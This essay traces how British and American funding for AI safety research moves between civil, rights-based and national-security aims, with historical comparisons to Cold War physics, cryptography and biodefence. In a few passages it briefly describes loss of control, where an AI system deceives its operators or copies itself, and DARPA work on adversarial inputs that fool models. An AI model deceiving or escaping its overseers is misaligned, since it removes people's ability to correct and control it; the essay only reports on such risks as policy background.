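# How Government Funding for AI Safety Research Shifts Between Civil and National-Security Aims

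## What do governments pay for when they fund AI safety research?

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI). The harm may come from people who misuse a system, from a system that behaves unreliably, or from one that escapes human control. Governments paid for this work well before chatbots became popular. They give grants to universities and run military research programmes, and since 2023 Britain and the United States have also employed their own researchers to test the most advanced models.

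Governments fund AI safety research for different reasons, and the balance among those reasons shifts over time. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and four months later the United States removed "safety" from its own institute's name. How much the research changed along with the names depends partly on what governments were funding before.

### Three aims and one experiment

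Civil aims are public purposes outside defence, intelligence and policing, such as reliable products, public health, consumer protection and scientific knowledge. Rights-based aims are the civil aims that concern people's legal and moral claims, such as fair treatment, privacy and free expression. National-security aims are to protect the state and its population from hostile or catastrophic threats, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or a foreign army's technical lead. A hospital's diagnostic model that fails on scans from a new machine is a civil problem, and one that fails more often on scans of Black patients is also a rights-based problem. A model that helps an amateur grow a pathogen is a national-security problem.

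AI security work can have an entirely civil purpose. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding document from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, defines AI safety broadly, as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether physical, psychological, social or economic. It defines AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks. By that definition, a bank that hardens its fraud detector against tampering is doing AI security.

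Often one experiment serves all three aims, as with tests of persuasion. British officials listed persuasion for testing under both "dual-use capabilities", beside cybercrime and weapons acquisition, and "societal impacts", beside privacy harms and biased outputs. (Dual-use research is research whose results serve both civil and military purposes; the officials meant abilities that malicious people could use to cause harm.) To measure persuasion, an evaluator might ask a thousand people how far they agree with a claim, on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of them then chat with a model instructed to change their minds, while the other half chat with the same model about something else. Afterwards the evaluator asks everyone again. If the first group has moved 9 points on average towards the model's side and the second group has moved 2, the persuasive effect is 7 points.

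A health department wants to know how persuasive a model is because people ask chatbots about medicines, and wrong answers do more damage when they are persuasive. Anyone concerned with rights wants to know because people have a claim to form their opinions freely; the AI Security Institute now describes its work on "human influence" partly as a question about individual autonomy. An intelligence agency wants to judge how much a hostile state's propaganda would gain. The same experiment serves all three, but their aims lead to different follow-up experiments. A funder concerned with rights would probably ask whether the model shifts the opinions of old or poorly educated people more, while one concerned with security would ask how well it works when a propaganda office uses it. The two might also disagree about whether to publish the instructions that worked best.

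Loss of control doesn't fit this scheme well. British officials used the term to mean that human overseers could no longer constrain a system, perhaps because it could deceive its operators or copy itself. This can happen without an enemy, and engineers study milder versions of it as reliability problems. But a catastrophic loss of control would threaten a whole population, so it is also a national-security matter.

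### Who pays

Four kinds of public body fund most of the research covered here. Science agencies give grants to universities and non-profit organisations after experts review their proposals. The main one in this history is the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Standards bodies develop measurement methods for others to use. The American one is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency within the Department of Commerce. Defence research agencies pay universities and companies for research intended for military use. The best known is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The US intelligence agencies have their own research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA).

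Government AI institutes are the newest kind. They employ technical staff who test models directly, with access that the developers have agreed to give.

The British government announced a taskforce in April 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In the institute's founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that only governments can run evaluations on national-security issues, because these evaluations "require access to very sensitive knowledge".

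The Department of Commerce announced an American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, in the same month and placed it inside NIST. According to a note later added to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

The British claim about secret knowledge is plausible for a subject like nuclear weapons, where an outsider cannot lawfully know which of a model's answers are dangerous. But officials offered no example, and "issues related to national security" can be interpreted broadly. Officials also wrote in the same document that the institute would concentrate on research that nobody else could do or was doing. A university can test a model for bias about as well as a ministry can, so together the two statements give national-security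 testing priority over the institute's other work.

### Five ways a priority can change

A government can change what it pays for by changing the budget, the mandate, the department in charge, the grant conditions or the publication rules. It can change each of these independently.

DARPA requested $22 million for a programme named ASIMOV, up from a request of $5 million the year before, according to Defense One's *The big AI research DARPA is funding this year* (2024). The programme tests how well the Defense Department's autonomous weapons keep to the department's own safety and ethics principles. An agency can spend the money it requests only after Congress passes a law appropriating it.

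A mandate is the official statement of what a public body should and should not work on. When the British taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, it kept its safety research and evaluations. Its two other tasks, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British AI capabilities, stayed with the department.

Moving a body to another department changes whom its staff answer to. Other departments can also join its work without a move. CAISI has stayed inside civilian NIST, but since November 2024 it has chaired a taskforce on national-security testing. The taskforce's founding members included the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and by May 2026, according to NIST, more than ten agencies took part. The department in charge is also an unreliable guide to what the research is about. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) mentions that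 IARPA was looking for ways to protect information about the individuals in a training dataset, so an intelligence budget was paying for work on a privacy problem.

Grant conditions attract less attention than budgets but can matter as much. NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, excluded research on securing AI systems against adversaries, a branch of AI safety that DARPA was funding at the time. NSF may have excluded this work only to avoid overlap with its separate programme for trustworthy cyberspace, but applicants still could not get it funded under this call.

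Publication rules determine who can use the results, and a funder's military or civil status did not reliably predict how open it was. In December 2021, DARPA released the test tools and datasets from one of its AI defence programmes for anyone to use (DARPA, 2021). The British institute belonged to a civilian department, and its founders promised to share its evaluation results "as appropriate".

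### Civil and rights-based programmes before 2024

The UK government began by funding advice on ethics. In April 2018 it announced a £9 million Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise on safe and ethical uses of data and AI while helping to protect consumers. The centre's chair, Roger Taylor, described its plans to MPs in February 2019 (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2019). The centre had £2.5 million for the next twelve months and two reviews under way. One examined bias in algorithms in fields such as policing, recruitment and finance, including whether organisations that buy such systems can be confident that the systems comply with equalities and human rights law. The other examined the targeting of online messages at particular people. The centre could only advise, and it agreed its programme each year with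 the minister.

Almost all of this work was rights-based. It was closer to policy advice than to laboratory research, so the centre is a borderline case of AI safety research, and its small budget is a poor measure of what Britain spent on the science.

In the United States, the clearest rights-based programme was Fairness in AI, which NSF ran jointly with Amazon. NSF (2019) offered $7.6 million for the first round, in six to nine grants of $750,000 to $1.25 million each. It asked for research on non-discrimination, due process and explainable decisions. Applicants might look for statistical methods that detect bias in a system while it runs, or prove that certain definitions of fairness contradict one another. Amazon paid part of the cost but had no role in choosing the winners. The programme also had an economic aim, since NSF hoped that more people would accept fairer systems and that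 this would help the country profit from AI.

NSF and Amazon each intended to give about $10 million over three years, for a total of $20 million, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). The last round was worth up to $9.5 million (NSF, 2022). The awards in NSF's listings add up to less than the full total because the listings leave out Amazon's share, as NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* explains.

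The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme followed in February 2023, with $10 million a year for two years. NSF's partners this time were Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, and the related foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, which had a civil aim and a demanding definition of safety. Applicants had to state precisely what safety meant for their system, list the assumptions about its surroundings on which their safety guarantee depended, and support that guarantee with proof or experiment. NSF counted a system as unsafe if it crashed or made errors, reported unjustified confidence on unfamiliar data, or competently pursued an objective nobody intended. The last of these is a central worry of researchers who study loss of control.

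The first awards totalled $10.9 million for eleven projects. Most of the projects NSF listed have clear civil uses. A team at Virginia Tech and Berkeley worked on power systems under rare events, and one at the University of Virginia built a stress test for the software of self-driving vehicles. Although the programme was about reliability, it also paid for some rights-based work. A group in Los Angeles and Illinois promised to check the output of generative models, with benefits that included preventing discrimination.

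### Military programmes before 2024

DARPA had been working on related problems for years. Its explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021, according to Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. Two other programmes, Assured Autonomy and Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), overlapped with it. The sums below are in millions of dollars and come from two parts of DARPA's March 2019 budget submission, *RDT&E Project Justification* and *RDT&E Budget Item Justification*.

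| Programme | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 (request) | Military purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | 17.4 | 18.8 | 26.1 | Explanations that military users can understand and trust |
| Assured Autonomy | 15.7 | 17.5 | 25.6 | Faster deployment of autonomous systems that learn |
| GARD | – | 6.1 | 17.2 | Reliance on machine learning in contested environments |

The explainable AI programme funded new kinds of model whose reasoning a person can follow, and interfaces that turn that reasoning into useful explanations for the user. Researchers then tested both on problems in data analysis and autonomous systems. DARPA justified the programme to Congress by citing the needs of commanders and soldiers, but the programme's managers described a broader purpose to fellow scientists. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, Gunning and Aha named transport, medicine and finance,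 as well as defence, among the fields where machines could not explain their decisions. NSF, meanwhile, funded research on explanation through the Fairness in AI programme because people have a claim to know why a machine decided against them.

Engineers knew how to certify machines that do not learn and that work in familiar surroundings, but not machines that learn from data. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme addressed this gap by funding mathematical verification, simulated tests and monitors that detect when conditions have drifted from a system's training data. Four years later NSF's civil programme was paying the University of Wisconsin–Madison for algorithms that detect unfamiliar data in deployed systems, a problem on which the military had already spent tens of millions of dollars.

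GARD funded research on defences against deceptive inputs, which are data that an attacker alters so that a model misreads them. When DARPA (2019) launched the programme, it gave the civilian example of a self-driving car that mistook an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign, and called this a "safety challenge". Existing defences each protected against particular attacks that their designers had foreseen, and DARPA wanted more general ones. Its budget submission had already discussed battlefields, and the results were handed over for military use, as Harper (2024) reported in *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. In *SABER*, a later call for proposals, DARPA sought tools for attacking AI-enabled battlefield systems to find their weaknesses.

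DARPA's GARD programme and NSF's safe-systems programme both funded research on models that fail on inputs unlike those in their training data. NSF funded work on failures caused by things like snow or a worn road marking, while DARPA funded work on failures caused by an enemy. Much of the mathematics is the same, so a researcher could move from one funder to the other mainly by changing the assumed cause of the failure.

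The military was therefore funding the field substantially from early on, before the changes in Britain and the United States after 2023. The three DARPA programmes had a combined $42.5 million in 2019 alone, while the two NSF programmes were to cost about $40 million over their lifetimes, including contributions from private partners.

NSF also supported relevant work through ordinary grants, which carry no safety label, and DARPA's three programmes were part of a general expansion of its AI research. These programmes are therefore not enough to conclude that the military dominated. Highnam (2021), then DARPA's acting director, put the agency's "AI Next" campaign, which ranged from drug discovery to chip design, at $2 billion over five years. The budget line that included explainable AI and Assured Autonomy was due to grow from $69.2 million in 2018 to $161.2 million in 2020. Funding for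 these two programmes was also due to grow, but their share of that line was to fall from about 48 per cent to 32 per cent, so they may have been becoming a lower priority.

Government-wide totals do not show how much is spent on AI safety either, because they cover all AI research, most of which has nothing to do with safety. Federal Budget IQ (2019) put the 2020 request for AI research at non-defence agencies at $973.5 million, and quoted an official who put the Pentagon's AI investments at nearly $1 billion. The defence agencies did not release the details behind their figures. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, found that estimates of military AI research vary with the definitions used.

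### The institutes of 2023

British funding rose sharply in 2023, when the government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI, eleven times what it had announced for the ethics centre five years earlier. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the taskforce's money also had to cover its work on public services and national AI capability. The government promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, so long as the need remained. The AI Security Institute has since said its budget is £66 million a year.

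The advisers changed too. Taylor had told MPs about a board with a bishop, a fertility doctor, regulators and people from the data industry, and mentioned nobody from the security services. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce announced a board of AI researchers and members of the national-security community, explaining that several risks from the most advanced systems affect national security. According to techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*, the members included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, the deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security. The board also included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who led a non-profit research group on AI alignment. Most of AISI's advisers therefore had a background in AI research or security before the institute had published any evaluations.

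AISI's first testing programme was broad. Officials planned to evaluate dual-use capabilities, loss of control and how well safeguards resist determined attackers. They also planned to study privacy harms, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy, partly with data from systems already in use. Officials said AISI would not regulate, certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

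The American institute's initial tasks were more civil. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a law firm's summary from the day of the announcement, lists them as safety and testing standards, authentication of AI-generated content, mitigation of algorithmic discrimination, and privacy-preserving AI. The summary does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks, although the broad task of setting testing standards left room for both.

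## What happened to earlier research fields when security aims took over or withdrew?

Civilian scientists received security funding long before governments set up AI institutes. Four American cases have enough figures and arguments on record for a comparison: physics during the Cold War, defence-funded basic research after 1969, cryptography around 1980, and microbiology after the anthrax attacks of 2001.

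### Cold War physics

American spending on basic physics grew 25-fold between the eve of the Second World War and the early 1950s, according to a 1987 article by the historian Paul Forman, which Kaiser (2020) summarised in a lecture at MIT. Forman also found that defence agencies supplied 96 per cent of the funds for basic physics at universities in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954, although the government had set up the civilian NSF in between. Both percentages count the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) as a defence agency, which was nominally civilian but ran the nuclear-weapons complex.

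Forman argued that military money had redirected physics. On this view, physicists who believed they were doing basic research under military contracts had only "the illusion of autonomy", a phrase quoted by Wang in *The politics of big science in the Cold War*. Military sponsors drew them away from fundamental problems and towards devices, above all in quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser. Another historian, Stuart Leslie, reached a similar conclusion about MIT and Stanford. According to *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017), Leslie cautioned that military priorities pushed research in directions a traditional university would not have chosen.

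Daniel Kevles agreed with Forman about who funded physics, but found in *Cold war and hot physics* that the field flourished under its military patrons. Particle physics grew, as did branches with direct military uses, such as microelectronics. Kevles wrote that the field became more diverse as a result, and believed that most physicists were content to contribute to national security, especially after the Korean War began. In his view, physicists and the military depended on each other, and neither simply used the other.

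Wang tested the two views on the Stanford linear accelerator, a two-mile machine for studying subatomic particles. Stanford's physicists proposed it in 1957, at a cost of $78 million, and justified it almost entirely by its scientific value. The Navy had already paid for four smaller accelerators at Stanford. The physicists privately preferred the Navy as a sponsor because it left universities more freedom than the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did.

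Government officials made the Cold War arguments for the Stanford accelerator. When President Kennedy visited the AEC in 1961, the staff showed him charts of the world's accelerators, and he noticed that the Soviet machine was four times as powerful as the American one. Congress approved the Stanford project that September, when its estimated cost had reached $114 million. Physicists later used the accelerator to discover a particle called the tau lepton and to gather strong evidence for quarks.

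Wang concluded that the case fits Kevles's account somewhat better than Forman's. But it is only one case, and it comes from the years after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, when scientists had more influence in Washington than in the period Forman and Kevles had studied. Kennedy's budget director, David Bell, warned that money committed to particle physics could not also go to other sciences, a tradeoff that Kevles's account makes easy to overlook. Rivalry with the Soviet Union helped put particle physicists ahead of other scientists, and they got the machine they wanted.

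Some military sponsors asked for little in return. In the late 1950s and the 1960s, they paid for speculative experiments on gravity by Robert Dicke's group at Princeton. Peebles recounts in *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016) that the group often took up new lines of research and told its sponsors afterwards. He suggests that the work was cheap and harmless, might prove useful one day, and kept the military in touch with people whose advice it might need. Nonlinear optics had a more directly military origin. According to Physics Today's *Cold War science*, the historian Benjamin Wilson traced the whole field to hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers.

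Physicists did not give up fundamental questions even in the fields that best fit Forman's argument. For *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006), Bromberg read the papers of physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics and found that the same people worked on military devices and on the foundations of their subject. Bromberg's main example is one physicist, Marlan Scully, so the article is better evidence that the two kinds of work could coexist than of how a whole field divided its time.

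Military sponsors also did not always get the answers they wanted. Researchers on one military-funded project interviewed refugees from the Soviet Union and concluded that its political system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wished to believe. In their *Introduction* (2010) to a set of essays on Cold War science, Heyck and Kaiser used this case to argue that the source of funding did not determine the findings. The funding may still have determined what was studied, since a sponsor with no interest in the Soviet Union would hardly have paid for the interviews.

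The evidence supports the claim that military money made some branches of physics grow much faster than others, and that many more people entered the subject at the same time. Kaiser found that after 1945 the number of physics doctorates grew about twice as fast as the number in all other fields combined, and fell more steeply than the others when the boom ended. It is harder to show that the money distorted physics, because nobody can observe the course physics would have taken under other patrons. Wolfe, in *Defending Cold War Science*, adds that historians who follow the military's money leave out large areas of science in which the military had no special interest.

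### The Mansfield Amendment of 1969

During the Vietnam War, Congress tried to limit what research the Defense Department could fund. *Public Law 91-121* (1969) barred the department from using money authorised by the law for any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The rule was named after Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate.

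The law authorised about $7.2 billion for research and development by the three services and the defence agencies. Most weapons work could pass the test easily because its military function was obvious, as with a new radar. Basic research was much more at risk, because a physicist could no longer justify it by arguing that better knowledge of gravity might help the Air Force one day.

Scientists were divided about the rule. In February 1970 Physics Today reported that fundamental physics was among the most vulnerable areas and might absorb most of the cuts. Some university researchers feared that if they told the Pentagon their work was militarily useful, they might have to defend it to militant students who had previously heard it described as pure science. Many others welcomed the prospect of less military influence.

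In 1956 the Air Force began supporting research on gravitation, a small field, through a laboratory at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. According to *A Golden Age of General Relativity* (2016), the amendment ended that support in 1969. The amendment restricted what the military could fund but did not require any civilian agency to take over the work.

In April 1970 Mansfield asked the GAO, Congress's auditors, to check how the Defense Department was applying the rule, and the GAO answered in *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*. Congress softened the test later that year. The softer version, as codified in 1988 and reproduced in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), requires only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", which almost any work in electronics or computing could have, and leaves the judgement to the Secretary of Defense.

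The amendment is a weak explanation on its own for the shortage of money in AI research in the 1970s, although popular histories of AI often blame it. Its strict test applied for only about a year. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) had supported AI research at MIT and Stanford since 1963. Its computing office still had budget headings for "intelligent systems" and "speech understanding systems" in fiscal 1971, according to KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check*, an unsigned online history.

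Those headings do not show whether the amendment changed AI research either. ARPA could have kept its AI budget while shifting the money from open-ended research to projects with a stated use. Its managers could also have continued to apply the strict test out of caution after Congress relaxed it. To find out, a historian would need to compare the projects ARPA approved and rejected before and after 1969, and separate the effect of the law from that of disappointing results.

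The military's withdrawal from the universities was temporary. Some years later, the Defense Department's agencies and laboratories controlled more than half a billion dollars a year in basic research money, according to *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, an article in Science for the People, a magazine that campaigned against military research.

### Cryptography around 1980

Cryptography, the design of codes that keep messages secret, had long been done mostly at the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals-intelligence agency. In the 1970s university researchers began to publish strong codes of their own. The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt these codes, making their messages harder to read.

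The first public clash concerned the law on arms exports. In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to a professional engineering society that researchers who published papers on cryptography might be breaking that law. Two journalists at *Science*, Deborah Shapley and Gina Kolata, then discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA.

Three years later the dispute spread to research grants. Leonard Adleman, one of the three inventors of the widely used RSA code, had applied to NSF for funding. Landau explains in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that the NSA wanted to fund some of the computational mathematics proposals that NSF had received. On 27 August 1980 the *New York Times* reported on its front page that NSF was blocking funds for research on computer coding.

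The NSA might have paid for the same mathematics, but a researcher who accepted its money would then have depended on an agency with reasons to keep some results secret for the next grant. An NSF grant did not create this conflict of interest. If the NSA had become the main sponsor, it could have influenced the field without forbidding any research.

NSF's acting director, Donald Langenberg, set out a compromise in a letter to *Science* and *Nature* on 6 November 1980. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), NSF would continue to support cryptography, but would coordinate its grants with the NSA and encourage the NSA to start its own basic research programme. NSF would also ensure that its reporting requirements let it meet its duties on classified information. Under NSF's policy, information that might need classification had to go to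 an agency with the power to classify it. NSF approved Adleman's proposal on 9 December and attached a statement of this policy to the award.

Adleman therefore kept a civilian sponsor, but the new grant conditions gave the security agencies a possible way to obtain the results. A budget table would not show this change, because it would list the same agency's grant as civil research both before and after.

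The NSA also wanted to see papers before publication. It first sought a law to restrict them, but according to The Encryption Compendium, a collection of summaries of writing on encryption, the effort failed because it conflicted with the policy aims of Congress and the Carter administration. The NSA then turned to persuasion, and a study group of the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended that researchers and journals voluntarily seek the agency's approval before publishing. Much of the work was not secret and had NSF funding.

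Critics saw this voluntary system as a threat to free research. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* pointed out in June 1981 that any competent mathematician in the relevant fields could do such work. If so, American researchers who held back a paper might only have delayed their colleagues, while mathematicians abroad found the result themselves. Supporters could answer that even a short delay is of some value to an intelligence agency, and that voluntary restraint is much milder than a legal ban.

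Others thought the NSA had defined national security too narrowly. A report for the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, argued that the weakness of civilian communications was a growing threat to national security. By that argument, the government should support independent cryptographers because the country needed better encryption, even if the NSA then found some foreign messages harder to read. The dispute was partly between two security aims, and one of them, protecting civilian communications, was much the same as a civil aim.

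The effect of voluntary review is unknown because nobody counted the papers that researchers withdrew, weakened or never wrote. The friction lasted, and the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes conflicts over review clauses in research grants, contact with foreign visitors and NSA checks on material for open meetings. Suspicion of the NSA's part in civilian work returned decades later over a weakened NIST standard for generating random numbers.

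In 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a rule that officials could restrict the conduct or reporting of government-funded fundamental research only if they had classified it or a statute required the restriction. Grant officers did not always follow the rule. COGR, an association of research universities, later helped set up a task force of 20 institutions to identify grant and contract terms that conflicted with it.

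### Biodefence after 2001

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail. Seven federal departments and agencies had spent $414 million on civilian biodefence in fiscal 2001. By 2005, estimated spending had risen to $7.6 billion, about 18 times as much.

Much of the research money went to a civilian body, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its biodefence budget rose from $42 million in 2001 to $1,658 million in 2005, according to NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). The institute stayed in the health department while taking on a large national-security task.

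On 4 March 2005, *Science* published an open letter from 758 microbiologists to the director of NIH, Elias Zerhouni. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organised the letter, which argued that NIH was diverting money from projects of high public-health importance to projects that mattered for biodefence but little for public health. The Daily Princetonian's *Biologists criticize NIH focus* (2005) reported that all the signers had served on one of two groups of NIH review panels or had received grants through them. They therefore knew the field well but also had a stake in how NIH divided the money.

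The signers counted NIAID grants in two periods. The first three columns of figures below are theirs, and the last adjusts for the periods' different lengths.

| Subject of the grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in total | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |
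| Model microbes used in basic research | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |

The letter's figure of 1,500 per cent for the growth in bioweapons grants is slightly too high, since a rise from 33 to 497 is an increase of about 1,400 per cent. Its percentages for the two falls are correct. A larger problem, as NIAID objected, is that the first period lasted five years and the second only four years and four months. If NIAID awards its grants fairly evenly through the year, adjusting for this difference removes much of the fall for disease-causing microbes and about a fifth of the fall for model microbes.

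NIAID had two stronger objections. First, the signers had counted only grants that passed through four review panels, while the number of panels reviewing NIAID's grants in bacterial physiology had grown from 21 in 2000 to 30 in 2004. If applicants had moved to other panels, the signers would have mistaken the move for a loss of grants. Second, the signers had relied on searches of a public database of grant summaries. These searches could count grants that mentioned plague but did not study the bacterium that causes it, and applicants had good reason to mention plague more often after 2001.

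According to NIAID, its budget for everything except biodefence grew by 52 per cent between 2000 and 2005, from $1,744 million to $2,646 million. NIH's budget outside biodefence grew by 50 per cent over the same years, so other research at NIAID kept pace. NIAID also argued that the biodefence money was additional, because it would otherwise have gone to the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security, which might have had less interest in university microbiologists.

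Some of the money served both civil and security aims. NIAID used biodefence funds for work on tuberculosis, salmonella and shigella, which the signers had listed as important to public health. Its spending on tuberculosis research outside its own laboratories roughly doubled between 2000 and 2004, although part of the increase came from a general doubling of NIH's budget.

These figures cover all infectious disease and immunology, but the letter's signers were concerned with bacteria and basic microbiology, where funding can shrink even as the overall budget grows. NIAID did show that its awards in bacterial physiology had risen across all panels, but that count did not separate work on anthrax or plague from work on other bacteria.

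Another weakness of NIAID's table of grants as a reply is that a fall in new awards would take several years to appear fully in it. The table shows 3,376 grants outside biodefence in 2004, more than in 2000, but NIAID made only 845 new awards of this kind that year, so most of the grants must have begun earlier. The number of grants outside biodefence had nonetheless begun to fall, from 3,478 in 2003 to an expected 3,280 in 2005, which NIAID attributed to rising costs per grant and a flattening budget.

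Comparing grant counts before and after 2001 cannot by itself show that biodefence displaced other work, because the counts do not show what would have happened without the new money. Suppose a microbiologist studies a harmless soil bacterium until 2002 and then wins a grant to study anthrax. The signers' first category gains a grant and their third loses one. The counts would be the same whether the scientist chose to switch and NIAID rejected no applications on soil bacteria, or NIAID turned down a good soil proposal to pay for the anthrax one.

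The signers' own totals suggest that replacement explains at most part of the growth in grants on bioweapons agents. Those grants increased by roughly 108 a year while the other two categories together lost about 51, so NIAID's awards across all three rose from about 230 a year to about 287. New money must therefore have paid for at least half of that increase. The remaining 51 grants a year could reflect diverted money, scientists who changed subject, or the faults in the count.

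Better evidence would come from grant applications. If scientists were choosing to leave basic microbiology, NIAID would have received fewer proposals in that subject. If NIAID was diverting money away from it, the proposals would have kept coming but more of them would have failed. NIAID's published success rates for 2004 were similar, at 25.9 per cent for biodefence and 23.5 per cent for everything else, which counts against strong favouritism towards biodefence in that year. The figures do not show what happened to bacterial genetics in particular, or whether the rate for other work had fallen since 2000.

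The letter's signers complained of a massive outflow of "investigators" as well as money. Scientists did move, and NIAID did not deny it. It replied that those who changed subject were still adding to knowledge of infectious disease, and that fields always change as new opportunities appear. NIAID thereby conceded that new money can shrink a field even when the field's own budget isn't cut.

In one documented case, biodefence did take money from other research. In 2003 the White House budget office wanted NIAID to pay for developing an anthrax vaccine. NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, had arranged for an extra $250 million, but Congress removed the money and NIAID still had to pay for the vaccine. Fauci then planned to find $233 million within the existing budget over two years. Half of the first year's share was to come from biodefence and half from other work, including AIDS research. AIDS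 researchers protested and won support from two members of Congress. The sum was small compared with NIAID's $3.6 billion budget for that year, but the case contradicts the institute's later assurance that biodefence funding had not diverted resources from other important research.

NIH's shrinking budget could also explain lost grants, though mainly in later years. Fang and Casadevall (2009) found that the budget had fallen 13 per cent in five years, adjusted for inflation, and that the number of NIH's standard grants to individual investigators had fallen 46 per cent between 2000 and 2007. Most of the fall in the budget came after January 2005, when the signers' count ended, so it cannot explain much of the decline the signers reported.

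Soon 77 of NIH's own scientists raised similar complaints. Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reported that Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers of both groups. Miller's *Biodefense spending by the numbers* compared the two sides' data and found "certainly not a clear picture". The evidence indicates that grants for some basic microbiology fell, though probably by less than the letter claimed, but it doesn't establish how much of the fall biodefence caused.

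### How the four cases compare

In all four cases, security officials influenced what researchers studied or published mainly through money and agreements, and seldom through orders. They had more control over the subjects than over the results. The military paid for interviews with Soviet refugees but did not welcome the findings, and research funded by NIAID's biodefence money produced knowledge about ordinary infections. A funder can therefore change a field considerably while leaving scientists free to reach their own conclusions.

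The cases differ most in where the money came from. Physicists before 1957 had almost no other patron, so they could not easily refuse military support. Microbiologists after 2001 had a large and growing civilian budget, so they argued over relative shares of funding and the movement of people. The Mansfield Amendment brought no new money, and its effects show that withdrawing security funding does not automatically restore a civil programme. When the Air Force stopped funding research on gravitation, for example, the physicists had to find another sponsor.

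Secrecy was the central issue in cryptography, where little money was involved and anyone with the right training could work on the subject. Nobody could count the papers that authors had quietly decided not to publish. NIAID changed its priorities through public plans and ordinary grant competitions, so its critics could at least count the grants.

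## How did foreign-aid donors move from rights-based aims to security aims?

Foreign aid is easier to count than research grants. Rich governments have reported their aid to a single body, the Development Assistance Committee of the OECD, since 1960, so economists can follow many donors over decades and check whether security displaced other aims after the attacks of September 2001. Since 2018, however, the committee has counted only the "gift portion" of a loan in its headline totals, and the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) states that these totals are not comparable with the older ones. The OECD still publishes figures on the old basis.

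Most foreign aid has paid for development in a broad sense, such as clinics, schools and roads, and rights were never its main purpose. Donors promoted rights through smaller programmes and through conditions on who could receive money. In 1976 the US Congress made greater respect for human rights a goal of American aid and told officials to restrict the aid that abusive governments received, except in "extraordinary circumstances", which it left largely undefined. There is therefore much more evidence about a shift from fighting poverty to pursuing security than about a shift from promoting rights to pursuing it.

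### What it means to securitise aid

Securitisation occurs when people come to treat an issue as a security threat, which changes who handles it and under what rules. A donor can securitise aid by choosing different recipients, paying for different projects, or giving a new justification for the same projects.

A donor can shift its aid toward security by changing where it spends, what it funds, or how it justifies the spending. Suppose it spends £10 million a year on schools in Malawi. It could close them and open schools in Pakistan, because armed groups recruit there, and a table of aid by country would show the change. It could stay in Malawi but train border police instead, and a table of aid by purpose would show that. Or it could keep the schools and tell its parliament that educated children are less likely to become terrorists, which neither table would show.

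A new justification can still affect the budget. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 argued that poverty and weak institutions could leave states vulnerable to terrorist networks. According to *The Global War on Terror and U.S. Development Assistance* (Moss, Roodman and Standley, 2005), this argument helped justify more development spending.

*The securitization of foreign aid* (Brown and Grävingholt, 2016) collects studies of six of the world's largest donors. Security concerns had influenced aid in every case, though to varying degrees, and in some cases the influence did not appear to be a problem. In the closing chapter, Brown, Grävingholt and Raddatz date the new era in foreign aid to the September 11 attacks of 2001.

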